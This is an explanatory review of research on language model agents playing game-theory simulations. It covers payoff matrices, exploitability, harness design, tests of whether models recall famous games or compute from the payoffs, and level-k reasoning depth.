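# How well language model agents reason strategically in game simulations

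## Games, strategic reasoning and how language model agents are placed in simulations

In a game simulation with language model agents, a large language model, which is a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to write more of it, plays a game with set rules and payoffs. The game can be a single choice between two letters or a long negotiation, and the other players may be language models, ordinary programs or people. Some researchers run these simulations to find out how well the models deal with opponents. Others use the models in place of human subjects to learn what people would do.

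Both lines of work borrow their vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general form in 1944. Economists knew many of the games that language models now play long before such models existed.

### When a choice is strategic

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action in light of what others are likely to do, knowing that they reason too. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) defines it similarly, as choosing the best course of action by predicting and adapting to what others do. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from other kinds of reasoning, such as solving an equation, by the need to anticipate a counterpart.

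The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses a story about three bridges to distinguish strategic reasoning from simply comparing risks. A traveller must cross a river by one of the bridges. One is safe, falling rocks kill one person in ten on another, and cobras kill one in five on the last. The traveller only has to compare the risks and take the safe bridge, because the rocks and cobras don't respond to the traveller's plans. The problem changes if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer on the far bank can wait at only one bridge. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the pursuer will probably wait there, and the fugitive should therefore risk the rocks. But the pursuer can work that out too, along with any other argument that singles out one bridge for the fugitive.

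An experimenter who wants to test strategic reasoning needs the version with the pursuer. This is harder to arrange than it sounds. Even the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous game, doesn't test strategic reasoning when the players meet only once.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing what the other chose. A payoff matrix is a table that gives each player's reward for every combination of actions. The numbers below come from *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), in which seven language models played the game over repeated rounds. Each cell lists the row player's points first.

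| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. In both cases, defecting is Row's best response, meaning the action that earns the most given what the other player does. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating. Column faces the same payoffs, so both players defect and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

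Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player can move from 3 points to 5 by defecting. The same is true whenever a player earns most by defecting alone, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and least by cooperating alone.

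The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for the equilibrium, in which both players defect, requires only that each player know their own payoffs. A model that defects once may have done no more than compare its own payoffs, 5 with 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 with 0 if the other player defects. It could do this without representing the other player's preferences, or even that the other player has any.

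Repetition changes the problem, because a player who defects now may lose the other player's cooperation later. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, saw this in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection. John Nash commented that this did not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's language models played fifteen rounds without being told when the game would end. In that setting, a player who expects enough from future rounds can cooperate as part of an equilibrium, and that expectation depends on how the player judges the other.

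### Matching pennies

Players of matching pennies must make such a judgement from the start. Two players, Row and Column, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Row wins a point from Column if the coins match and loses a point to Column if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so a table of Row's payoffs is enough.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
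|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Row shows tails | −1 | +1 |

Neither player has a dominant action in this game. If both choose heads, Column does better by switching to tails. Row then does better by switching to tails, Column by returning to heads, and Row by returning to heads, which starts the cycle again. No pair of fixed choices is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the fugitive faces the same problem in a larger game.

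A mixed strategy solves this problem by choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. If Row shows heads exactly half the time, Column breaks even on average with either heads or tails and gains nothing by guessing. The same is true for Row if Column shows heads half the time. In equilibrium, both players choose heads and tails with equal probability so that neither can learn a pattern to exploit.

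Matching pennies is also a game of imperfect information, which means that a player cannot see everything that matters, in this case the other player's coin. In chess nothing is hidden. Card games keep more information hidden, and for longer. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, built a program that generates new two-player betting games. One of these games deals each player three private cards from a deck of eight, with chances to peek at the opponent's hand between bets. A bet in such a game puts chips at stake and also gives the opponent a clue about the bettor's cards.

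### Exploitability

In a zero-sum game, an opponent can exploit a player who departs from the equilibrium. Exploitability measures how much best-responding opponents could gain against given strategies. The definition below follows *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

Let A be the table of Row's payoffs, p the list of probabilities with which Row plays each action, and q the same list for Column. The product Aq then gives the average payoff of each of Row's actions against Column's mix, and pᵀA gives what Row would receive on average for each action Column might take. On current play Row earns pᵀAq. Row could have earned the largest entry of Aq, so Row's missed gain is max_i (Aq)_i − pᵀAq. Column wants Row's payoff to be small and could have forced it down to the smallest entry of pᵀA, so Column's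 missed gain is pᵀAq − min_j (pᵀA)_j. Add the two and the middle term cancels:

exploitability = max_i (Aq)_i − min_j (pᵀA)_j

It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and nowhere else.

In a game of matching pennies where Row shows heads 70% of the time and Column shows heads 50% of the time, p = (0.7, 0.3) and q = (0.5, 0.5). Both of Row's actions average 0 against Column's even mix, so the first term is 0. Row would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if Column always showed heads, and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if Column always showed tails. The second term is the smaller of these, −0.4, so exploitability is 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4 points per round.

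All of the 0.4 comes from Row's bias towards heads, since Column could switch to tails every time, winning seven rounds in ten and losing three. But as long as Column keeps mixing evenly, Row breaks even on average, as a perfect player would, so a tally of wins and losses would not reveal the bias. Nie and colleagues divide the 0.4 by twice the range of the payoffs to make different games comparable, which gives 0.10. They count a game as solved only below 0.10, so this pair of strategies would narrowly miss.

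Calculating exploitability requires the players' full strategies. An experimenter can ask a model to write its strategy down for a small matrix but must otherwise estimate it from many rounds. The calculation is also difficult for large games, and Shadarevian and colleagues could solve only 27 of their 50 benchmark games exactly. Low exploitability doesn't guarantee high winnings either. If Row plays heads 70% of the time, a Column player who sticks to the even mix is safe but earns nothing on average, while one who switches to tails earns 0.4 a round but becomes exploitable. "Playing well" can mean either being hard to exploit or winning more, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers measured.

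### One round of a simulation

A language model by itself only turns text into text. To make it a player, researchers connect it to a harness, software that gives it the rules and the history of play, reads its reply and records a move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as the model plus its harness. Suppose two such agents have reached the fourth round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

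The harness first assembles a prompt containing the rules and payoffs, the model's role, the moves of rounds one to three, and the actions now available. Shadarevian and colleagues send the rulebook as a standing instruction, then add at each turn what the player could have observed so far and a menu of legal actions. Researchers also choose how to word the prompt. The prompt in *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) describes the opponent only as "another participant", names the actions with neutral letters such as J and F, and lists the earnings in dollars, though nobody pays them out. It does not tell the model to earn as much as possible, whereas Shadarevian and colleagues told their models to maximise expected chips.

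The model then writes its reply, which usually begins with a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it gives its action. In round four, the model might write that the other player has cooperated three times, and that defecting would bring 5 points now but probably end the cooperation. Experimenters can also switch the reasoning off, in which case the whole reply is a single letter. With commercial models, they often see only a summary of the reasoning because the companies withhold the full text.

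Next, a small program called a parser searches the reply for the move. Foster makes this easy by asking the model to end with a fixed sentence, "Therefore, I choose X". Shadarevian and colleagues ask for JSON, a structured text format. Their parser repairs small errors and plays a random legal action when the repair fails. This happened in at most 0.33% of any model's moves. Cruder parsers have entered moves that the model did not choose.

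After both players have moved, the game engine looks up the matching cell in the payoff matrix and gives each player their points, say 3 each. The harness adds the round to the history, so the prompt for round five is slightly longer.

That last step matters because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so its only record of the game is the text the harness sends back. The design of a simulation therefore determines which parts of strategic reasoning can appear. In the GENSTRAT tournament, every match is a single deal, with no record of earlier deals and no hint of who the opponent is, so the tournament cannot test whether a model learns an opponent's habits over time. Foster starts each matching pennies decision in a fresh conversation.

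### Measuring ability and standing in for people

Shadarevian and colleagues ran their simulation to measure the models' ability. They drew 50 games from their generator, so that no model could have memorised the solutions, and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches for chips. Studies of this kind compare a model's play with that of other players and with perfect play.

Foster treats language models as experimental subjects, like an economist's students in a laboratory, and compares their choices both with equilibrium and with what people did in the same game. Van Duijn and colleagues list simulations of human behaviour among the main uses of interacting agents. A model used in place of a human subject is a human stand-in, and it is judged by how closely it matches human behaviour, mistakes included. People often depart from equilibrium, so an agent that never does would top a ranking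 of ability but mislead anyone who used it to forecast what people will do.

A single experiment can lead people to claim that an agent plays well, that it chooses its moves by reasoning about the other players, and that it plays as humans do. They often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

The claim that agents reason strategically is the hardest to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory distinguishes strategic reasoning from merely strategic behaviour, noting that habit or natural selection can produce behaviour that fits the theory without any deliberation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun settle for a behavioural standard, under which an agent models others if it acts as though it holds, updates and uses a picture of their beliefs and motives. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that take in images as well as text, tests one part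 of this by scoring how often a model correctly predicts the other players' next actions.

A lopsided version of matching pennies shows how the three claims come apart. The economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran a game of this form with human subjects in 2001, and Foster gave it to six current models. Row wants to match, Column wants to mismatch, and one of Row's prizes is very large. With a base prize of $10 the payoffs are:

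| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, each player's mix must leave the other with no reason to prefer either action. Column's payoffs are as balanced as in ordinary matching pennies, so Row must still play Top half the time, whatever the size of the $80 prize. Column adjusts to the prize instead, playing Left only one time in eight. Most people find this odd, and they do not play that way. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96% of the subjects playing as Row chose Top.

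Three hypothetical agents could take that seat. A coin-tosser picks at random, without considering the payoffs or Column. Column averages $15 against it whatever Column does, so the coin-tosser plays perfectly in the sense that an opponent can't exploit it, but it doesn't play like a person. A prize-chaser always picks Top because 80 is the biggest number in the table. It looks human, but it hasn't reasoned about Column either, and a Column player who notices will go Right every time and collect $20. A second-guesser expects Column to anticipate Top and choose Right, so it picks Bottom, which pays $20 against Right instead of $10. This is real reasoning about another player, of the stepwise kind that economists call level-k reasoning. But an agent that always picks Bottom is as easy to exploit as one that always picks Top, and hardly any of the human subjects chose Bottom.

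With reasoning switched on, the six models Foster tested chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. By that figure, they could stand in for Goeree and Holt's subjects but do not play the equilibrium. The figure doesn't distinguish an agent that chases the prize from one that reasons at length and still chooses Top, but the text of the replies suggests that prize-chasing is not the full explanation. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies. In all 28 from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. Claude Haiku 5.5 did the same in all 20 of its sampled replies as Column.

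The GENSTRAT tournament provides a different kind of evidence that good play is separate from reasoning about others. In the games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve, the five strongest models roughly broke even against a perfect opponent, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal. But models that reasoned more about their opponents, as scored by another language model, did not win more, even in games where the opponent's identity mattered most. This finding may not carry over to longer games, because players who face a stranger for a single deal have little information about their opponent.

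## Whether models work out a game from its payoffs or recall a familiar one

Before an agent can reason about another player, it has to understand what payoff each player gets from each combination of actions. A language model may be able to skip this step when the game is famous. Textbooks, lecture notes and web pages have explained the prisoner's dilemma for decades, nearly always concluding that a rational player defects in a single round, and developers train models on such pages. A model that has learned this conclusion can give the right move, and even the textbook argument for it, without comparing any payoffs.

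This is a form of training-data contamination, in which a test's questions or answers were in the text the model learned from. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much with games, because a model may recognise a familiar game in a new story. For example, a new story about two firms setting prices is still a prisoner's dilemma if the payoffs have the same order.

Researchers have tried to separate recall from computation in three ways. The first is to remove a famous game's name, story and action labels but keep its payoffs. An agent that works from the payoffs should play as before. The second is to keep the familiar wording but change the payoffs so that the textbook move becomes a mistake. An agent that relies on recall should then choose a different move from one that computes the answer. The third is to generate payoffs at random, which leaves no published answer to recall. A model that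 fails on these games probably can't compute the answer, but the failure doesn't show how it got the famous games right.

### Removing the names

Models may still recognise a game that is only partly disguised. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), models played a hundred rounds under a prompt that never named the game or mentioned prisons, so that they would not recognise it. But the actions were still called "cooperate" and "defect", and the game used ordinary payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1.

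*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested which parts of the prompt affect play. Each of four open models played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, replying with an action and no reasoning. The original prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The researchers then removed the statement about equilibrium, removed the game's name, doubled each payoff and added one, and finally replaced the action labels with Circle and Square. None of these changes affects which action has the higher payoff. The table gives the share of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

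| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No equilibrium hint | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the action was labeled "cooperate", but no longer did so reliably when the word was removed. The small model defected in 98% of rounds of the named game, which looked like competent equilibrium play. Without the name, it cooperated about half the time on the same payoffs, so it had been responding to the name rather than the payoffs.

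Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the small model with a logit lens, which shows the action the model would favour if its computation stopped after a given layer. When the prompt used the words Cooperate and Defect, the late layers shifted strongly towards cooperation, and the final layer partly reversed the shift. There was no late shift when the prompt used Circle and Square instead.

These results come from 2024 models answering without step-by-step reasoning. When asked to reason step by step before each move, Llama-3-70B went from always cooperating in the named game to almost always defecting. The word "cooperate" may therefore have much less effect on a model that writes out its reasoning.

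### Changing the payoffs

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) altered the payoffs of two famous games. Their change to the prisoner's dilemma amounts to swapping the 4 and the 6. The table gives one player's points, and the other player faces the same choice.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
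|---|---|---|
| **Original:** cooperate | 4 | 1 |
| **Original:** defect | 6 | 2 |
| **Altered:** cooperate | 6 | 1 |
| **Altered:** defect | 4 | 2 |

In the original game, defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the altered game, defecting is still the better reply to a defector, but cooperating is now the better reply to a cooperator. This is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two pure-strategy equilibria, one where both players cooperate and one where both defect.

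The best move now depends on how likely a player thinks the other is to cooperate. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p on average and defecting earns 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Cooperating is better whenever p is above one third, so a model that recites "defection dominates" gets the altered game wrong. For example, a player who thinks cooperation and defection are equally likely should cooperate, which earns an average of 3.5 points instead of 3. In the original game, the same player should defect, which earns an average of 4 points instead of 2.5.

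Georgousis and colleagues had six models play sixteen rounds against copies of themselves and against simple programs, one of which always defected in the original game. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 played with and without extended reasoning. If both players cooperate in all sixteen rounds, each earns 64 points in the original game and 96 in the altered one.

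Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 cooperated with their copies in every round of the original game, scoring exactly 64, and nearly always scored 96 in the altered one. They would also have scored 96 if they had ignored the new payoffs and kept making the same moves, so the score alone doesn't establish the researchers' interpretation that these models respond to changed incentives.

Their games against the programs are better evidence. One program soon settled on defecting in the original game, and most models cooperated with it in only 10% to 20% of rounds. In the altered game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated with the same program in almost every round. The difference may be partly due to the program, whose own moves also changed with the payoffs.

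Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning is a fairer test, because it started out defecting. With the plainest prompt, it averaged 32 points against its copy in the original game, which is the score for mutual defection throughout. After the change it averaged 68, with a standard deviation of about 33, which suggests that some matches reached cooperation while others stayed near mutual defection. DeepSeek R1 changed less, and most of its averages against copies remained in the thirties. Constant defection can be consistent with a correct reading of the altered game, since mutual defection is still an equilibrium. But defecting is the better choice only against a player expected to defect more than two times in three.

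Georgousis and colleagues also renamed the actions Stag and Hare but kept the payoffs. They report that this mostly affected weaker models, especially Mistral Large, and that it made even strong models slow to recognise a program with a fixed pattern. These results are hard to trust because their captions appear to have been swapped with those for renaming and new payoffs combined. In the results labelled as renaming alone, many models average 96 points against their copies, but two players of the original game can earn at most 8 points a round between them, or an average of 64 each over the match. The results labelled as the combined change never exceed 64. If the captions were swapped, renaming alone lowered Mistral Large's score by between 9 and 20 points under the plainest prompt and did not affect Claude 3.5 or Llama 3.3. The finding about slow recognition would then describe a game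 with different payoffs, in which the program no longer always defects.

The altered version of rock-paper-scissors gives a clearer result. The textbook strategy of playing each action a third of the time is correct only because the three actions are symmetric. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points at stake when rock meets paper. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, rock earns s − 3p on average, paper earns 3r − s, and scissors earns p − r. All three are equal when s = 3p = 3r, so the new equilibrium is 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. A player who still plays equal thirds loses an average of two thirds of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

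Many of the models still played each move about a third of the time. This looks like recall of a familiar answer, though a model could also work out the new mix and fail to produce it over a series of moves. The stronger Claude models adjusted more, at least against opponents with a pattern to exploit.

### Generating new games

Nie and colleagues avoided familiar games by generating zero-sum matrices of random whole numbers from −9 to 9. The model must give a mixed strategy for each player in JSON. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 50 matrices of each size.

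Two features of the scoring make the test easier than it sounds. The success threshold of 0.10 for scaled exploitability allows the two players' missed gains to add up to almost a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. The researchers also took four answers per game, calculated the exploitability of each and kept the best. Someone using the model without a solver would not know which of the four to pick.

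| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| The same, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% | not tested |
| Equal probability on every action | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Maximin rule | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on small games, best of four | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned on small games, first answer | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |

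On 5×5 matrices, the model solved one game in fifty, while giving every action the same probability solved two in fifty. The model did worse when given solved examples. Nie and colleagues suspect that it imitated the examples instead of learning the method, but they did not test this directly.

Under the maximin rule, each player chooses a single move, without mixing. Row picks the row whose worst payoff is highest, and Column picks the column where Row's best payoff is lowest. In a matrix with rows (3, −2) and (5, 1), the worst payoffs are −2 and 1, so Row picks the second row. Row could get as much as 5 in the first column but only 1 in the second, so Column picks the second column. Neither player can gain by switching, so these choices form the equilibrium.

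It works so well on 2×2 matrices because most of them don't need mixing. If the four payoffs are all different, a 2×2 game needs a mixed strategy only when its two largest payoffs are diagonally opposite. In a random game, the second largest payoff is equally likely to be in any of the three cells not holding the largest, and only one of those is diagonal to it. Two thirds of these games can therefore be solved by choosing a single action for each player. Qwen3.5-9B scored 34%, so it failed on at least about half of these easier games, and difficulty with mixing can't explain those failures.

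### Did the small model fail to compute or fail to answer?

Nie and colleagues conclude that models score well on named games through recall. Their evidence that models fail on anonymous games is stronger than their evidence for recall. They report perfect accuracy on textbook games but give no table of those results. Their comparison also changes the kind of game as well as removing the name, because textbook examples such as the prisoner's dilemma have pure-strategy equilibria and aren't zero-sum. Either change, or both, could explain the fall from perfect accuracy to 34%.

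Formatting is another possible cause. The researchers also tried Qwen3-32B, an older but larger model, and only 8% of its replies were valid, so they rightly don't treat its success rate of about 1% as a measure of its reasoning. But they don't report the rate of valid replies for Qwen3.5-9B, so some of its failures may also be malformed answers. Having to answer only in JSON also leaves little room for working, and few people could solve a 5×5 game by immediately writing down ten probabilities.

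Fine-tuning shows that the small model can learn to compute solutions. After the researchers trained it on fresh 2×2 and 3×3 matrices with answers from a solver, it solved 61% of 5×5 games, a size that never appeared in training. Some of that rise probably comes from learning the format, but not all of it can, because a well-formatted guess of equal probabilities solves only 4%. Reordering the rows and columns, or adding a constant to every payoff, also made little difference to the quality of the trained model's answers, as expected if the model works from the payoffs. In another version of the training, the researchers showed the model no solutions and rewarded it for low exploitability. It then solved an average of 37% of 5×5 games, but the three training runs ranged from 14% to 58%.

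The trained models failed almost completely at 12×12. To test why, Nie and colleagues first added irrelevant text to 3×3 problems until they were as long as 12×12 ones. The model still solved 83%, so length alone was not the obstacle. Next they hid a 3×3 game inside a 12×12 matrix. Every added row gave Row a lower payoff than any in the original game, and every added column gave Row a higher one, which is bad for Column. Sensible players ignore these additions, so the equilibrium stays the same. The model must still find the small game and write twelve probabilities for each player. Models trained on solver answers succeeded in 95% of games. When the extra space held random numbers instead, which changes the equilibrium, success fell to 6%.

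So the trained model had learned to discard useless actions, and could write long answers when most of the probabilities were zero. But the added rows and columns were easy to spot because their numbers lay outside the original range. The model still could not solve a large game in which many actions mattered, and its skill did not transfer reliably to other kinds of payoffs. On 10×10 games with payoffs drawn from a bell curve, the models trained on solver answers solved 44%, while assigning equal probability to every action solved 47% of a smaller sample.

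Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a similar weakness with a different method. They generated 48 games with two actions each, labelled the actions Circle and Square, and had copies of each model play 50 rounds. Play came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. The threshold was strict, since four stray moves in fifty by one player would be enough to miss an equilibrium without mixing. But no model came near the equilibrium in any of the twelve games that required mixing. This fits poorly with their conclusion that a word-triggered circuit, "rather than missing competence", keeps models from equilibrium play, because the models missed these equilibria even though neutral labels had removed the trigger.

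### What newer models might be doing

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues from tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that models reason rather than recall a familiar game. The models met situations that no earlier tournament could have contained, especially when they played each other. Their styles of play differed widely, although they had presumably all learned from the same literature. Their written explanations also tracked the opponent's behavior, sometimes with explicit probabilities.

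Recall could produce much of this. Tit for tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A model that remembers this rule can choose a sensible move after any history, even a new one. Differences in style may only mean that companies trained their models to favour different parts of the literature. The explanations are harder to attribute to recall, since a memorised answer would not change with the opponent. But a model can track an opponent's moves closely without checking the payoffs.

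Stronger models appear to do at least some computation. Shadarevian and colleagues generated new games because results on a fixed set of famous ones are a poor guide to how a model will play others. The strongest models played close to break-even in the new games, and they can't have done so by recalling textbook solutions.

Nobody seems to have published an altered-payoff test of the reasoning models released in 2026. Success on generated games can't replace one, because a model that can compute an equilibrium may still answer from memory when it recognises the game. Until someone swaps the 4 and the 6 for a current model that defects in the original game, its defection is weak evidence that it used the payoffs.

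## How many steps of reasoning about the other player models carry out

A player who has read the payoffs correctly still has to predict what the other player will do, and the other player is making a prediction too. The first player can stop after one step of reasoning, or go on to consider what the other player expects, and what the other player thinks the first player expects. Economists have been estimating how many of these steps people take since the mid-1990s, and researchers now fit the same formulas to language models' choices. The estimates need careful interpretation, because in many games players who take different numbers of steps make the same choice.

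### Level-k reasoning in the 11–20 game

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player does not reason about others. A level-k player believes that everyone else is at level k − 1 and best-responds to that belief. If a(k) is the action of a level-k player and BR(x) is the best response to x, then

a(k) = BR(a(k − 1)) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The formula doesn't define a(0), so the researcher has to decide what a player who doesn't reason about others would do. Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed the 11–20 game in 2012 to make that decision easy. Each player requests 11 to 20 units and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 units for requesting exactly one unit less than the other player. Someone who ignores the other player requests 20, the largest guaranteed payment.

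A level-1 player expects a request of 20 and asks for 19, which earns 19 + 20 = 39 units. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18. Each further level asks for one unit less, down to 11 at level 9. A level-10 player expects 11, cannot go below it, and does best by asking for 20, so the sequence starts again.

Three steps of reasoning would therefore produce a request of 17, but so could a random pick. A player capable of nine steps should still ask for 19 if it expects the other player to ask for 20, so a request of 19 doesn't mean that the player could reason no further. The level measures what a player believes about the opponent as well as how far the player can reason.

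### Mixtures of levels and noisy choices

The cognitive hierarchy model drops the assumption that everyone else is exactly one level down. A level-k player instead believes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution:

f(j) = e^(−τ) τ^j / j!

Here f(j) is the share of players at level j and τ is the average level. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. In the 11–20 game, asking for 19 earns 19 + 0.4 × 20 = 27 on average and asking for 18 earns 18 + 0.6 × 20 = 30, so the level-2 player asks for 18.

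A level-3 player believes that 28% of the others are at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2. Asking for 17 wins the bonus only against the level-2 players and earns 23.2 on average, while asking for 18 earns 26.3. The level-3 player therefore asks for 18, as a level-2 player does, so their requests can't be used to tell the two levels apart.

Both models assume that players above level 0 always choose what they believe is best. Quantal response equilibrium allows for mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. If U(a) is the average payoff of action a given how the others play, a player chooses a with probability

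P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ_b exp(λU(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely. As λ grows, the best action crowds out the rest. In the equilibrium, each player's U(a) comes from the others' actual, noisy probabilities, so players make imperfect choices but hold correct beliefs. Level-k players choose perfectly but often hold wrong beliefs.

Researchers can't compare λ across games whose payoffs have different scales, because only the product λU affects behaviour. Against someone certain to ask for 20 in the 11–20 game, asking for 19 earns 19 units more than asking for 20. With λ = 0.1, a player chooses 19 about exp(1.9) = 6.7 times as often as 20. If the units are dollars and the experimenter rewrites the payoffs in cents, the difference becomes 1,900 and the same behaviour gives λ = 0.001, even though the player is no more careless than before.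 One remedy is to rescale every game so that the worst payoff is 0 and the best is 1 before calculating λ.

### When an action reveals the depth of reasoning

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, show that a player's choices in a game can reveal little about how many steps of reasoning it carried out. In their example, two players divide a pool of items. Each claims a bundle, and neither gets anything if the claims overlap. The best response to any claim is to take everything that is left. Suppose the pool holds three books and two hats, and a level-0 player claims two books and a hat. A level-1 player responds to that claim by taking the remaining book and hat. A level-2 player responds to level 1 by claiming two books and a hat, as level 0 did. Levels 0 and 2 match whatever the level-0 player claims, provided both players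 value every item.

Their condition for a usable game is that every depth, up to the greatest one tested, maps to a different action. In symbols, a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever j ≠ k and neither exceeds that greatest depth. A game with few actions can meet this condition only when the greatest depth is small, because some action must repeat once all of them have been used. The prisoner's dilemma fails once depth 2 is tested, because players defect at every depth from 1 up.

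Zhang and Sarkar built four games that meet it.

| Game | Rules | Actions at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Choose 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the other player, or 8 for being exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66 … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10. Both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12. In a tie each receives 6 | 0, 1, 2 … 10 |
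| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20. Both players get their demands if these total 20 or less. Otherwise a strictly lower demand earns 80% of its value and the other player gets nothing | 20, 19, 18 … 11, 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring choose 1 to 20 and receive that amount, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

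In three of these games, the action changes by the same amount at almost every level, so a model could work out the first step and extrapolate. For example, it could calculate the level 6 action in the modified 11–20 game as 70 − 6 × 2 = 58. This shortcut fails in the ring game. A player who expects both neighbours to choose 11 would earn 8 + 10 = 18 by choosing 8, 20 by choosing the maximum, and 18 + 3 = 21 by choosing 18. The next action after 11 is therefore 18, whereas extrapolation would give 8.

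The only irregular step in the Nash demand game is the last one. Against a demand of 11, asking for the remaining 9 earns 9, while undercutting with 10 earns 80% of 10, or 8.

### When the model knows the opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The correct reply to each opponent is the action one level higher, so the correct replies ranged from level 1 to level 10. Each model played every combination of game, opponent and condition 20 times.

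In one condition, the prompt described the opponent. It described levels 0 to 3 in ordinary language, for example as a basic strategist who assumes the other player is naive. For levels 4 to 9, it gave the level number and explained what a level is. In the other condition, the model got no description but could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy with a description, then with past moves, at the least noisy setting.

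| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% / 81% | 54% / 14% | 49% / 2% | 41% / 61% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91% / 90.5% | 92.5% / 10% | 83.5% / 1% | 86% / 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5% / 90% | 87.5% / 14% | 88% / 2.5% | 71% / 66% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5% / 80.5% | 91% / 18% | 86.5% / 0.5% | 87% / 55% |

The ring figures leave out target depth 10, where the correct answer of 20 is also the level-0 action.

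When given a description, three of the models usually chose the right action, and Gemma 4 did worse only at depths 9 and 10. They scored between 71% and 87% in the ring game, which means they mostly weren't extrapolating. These models can therefore carry out nine or ten steps of reasoning about another player when the prompt fixes the number of steps. These results don't show how many steps they would take without that instruction.

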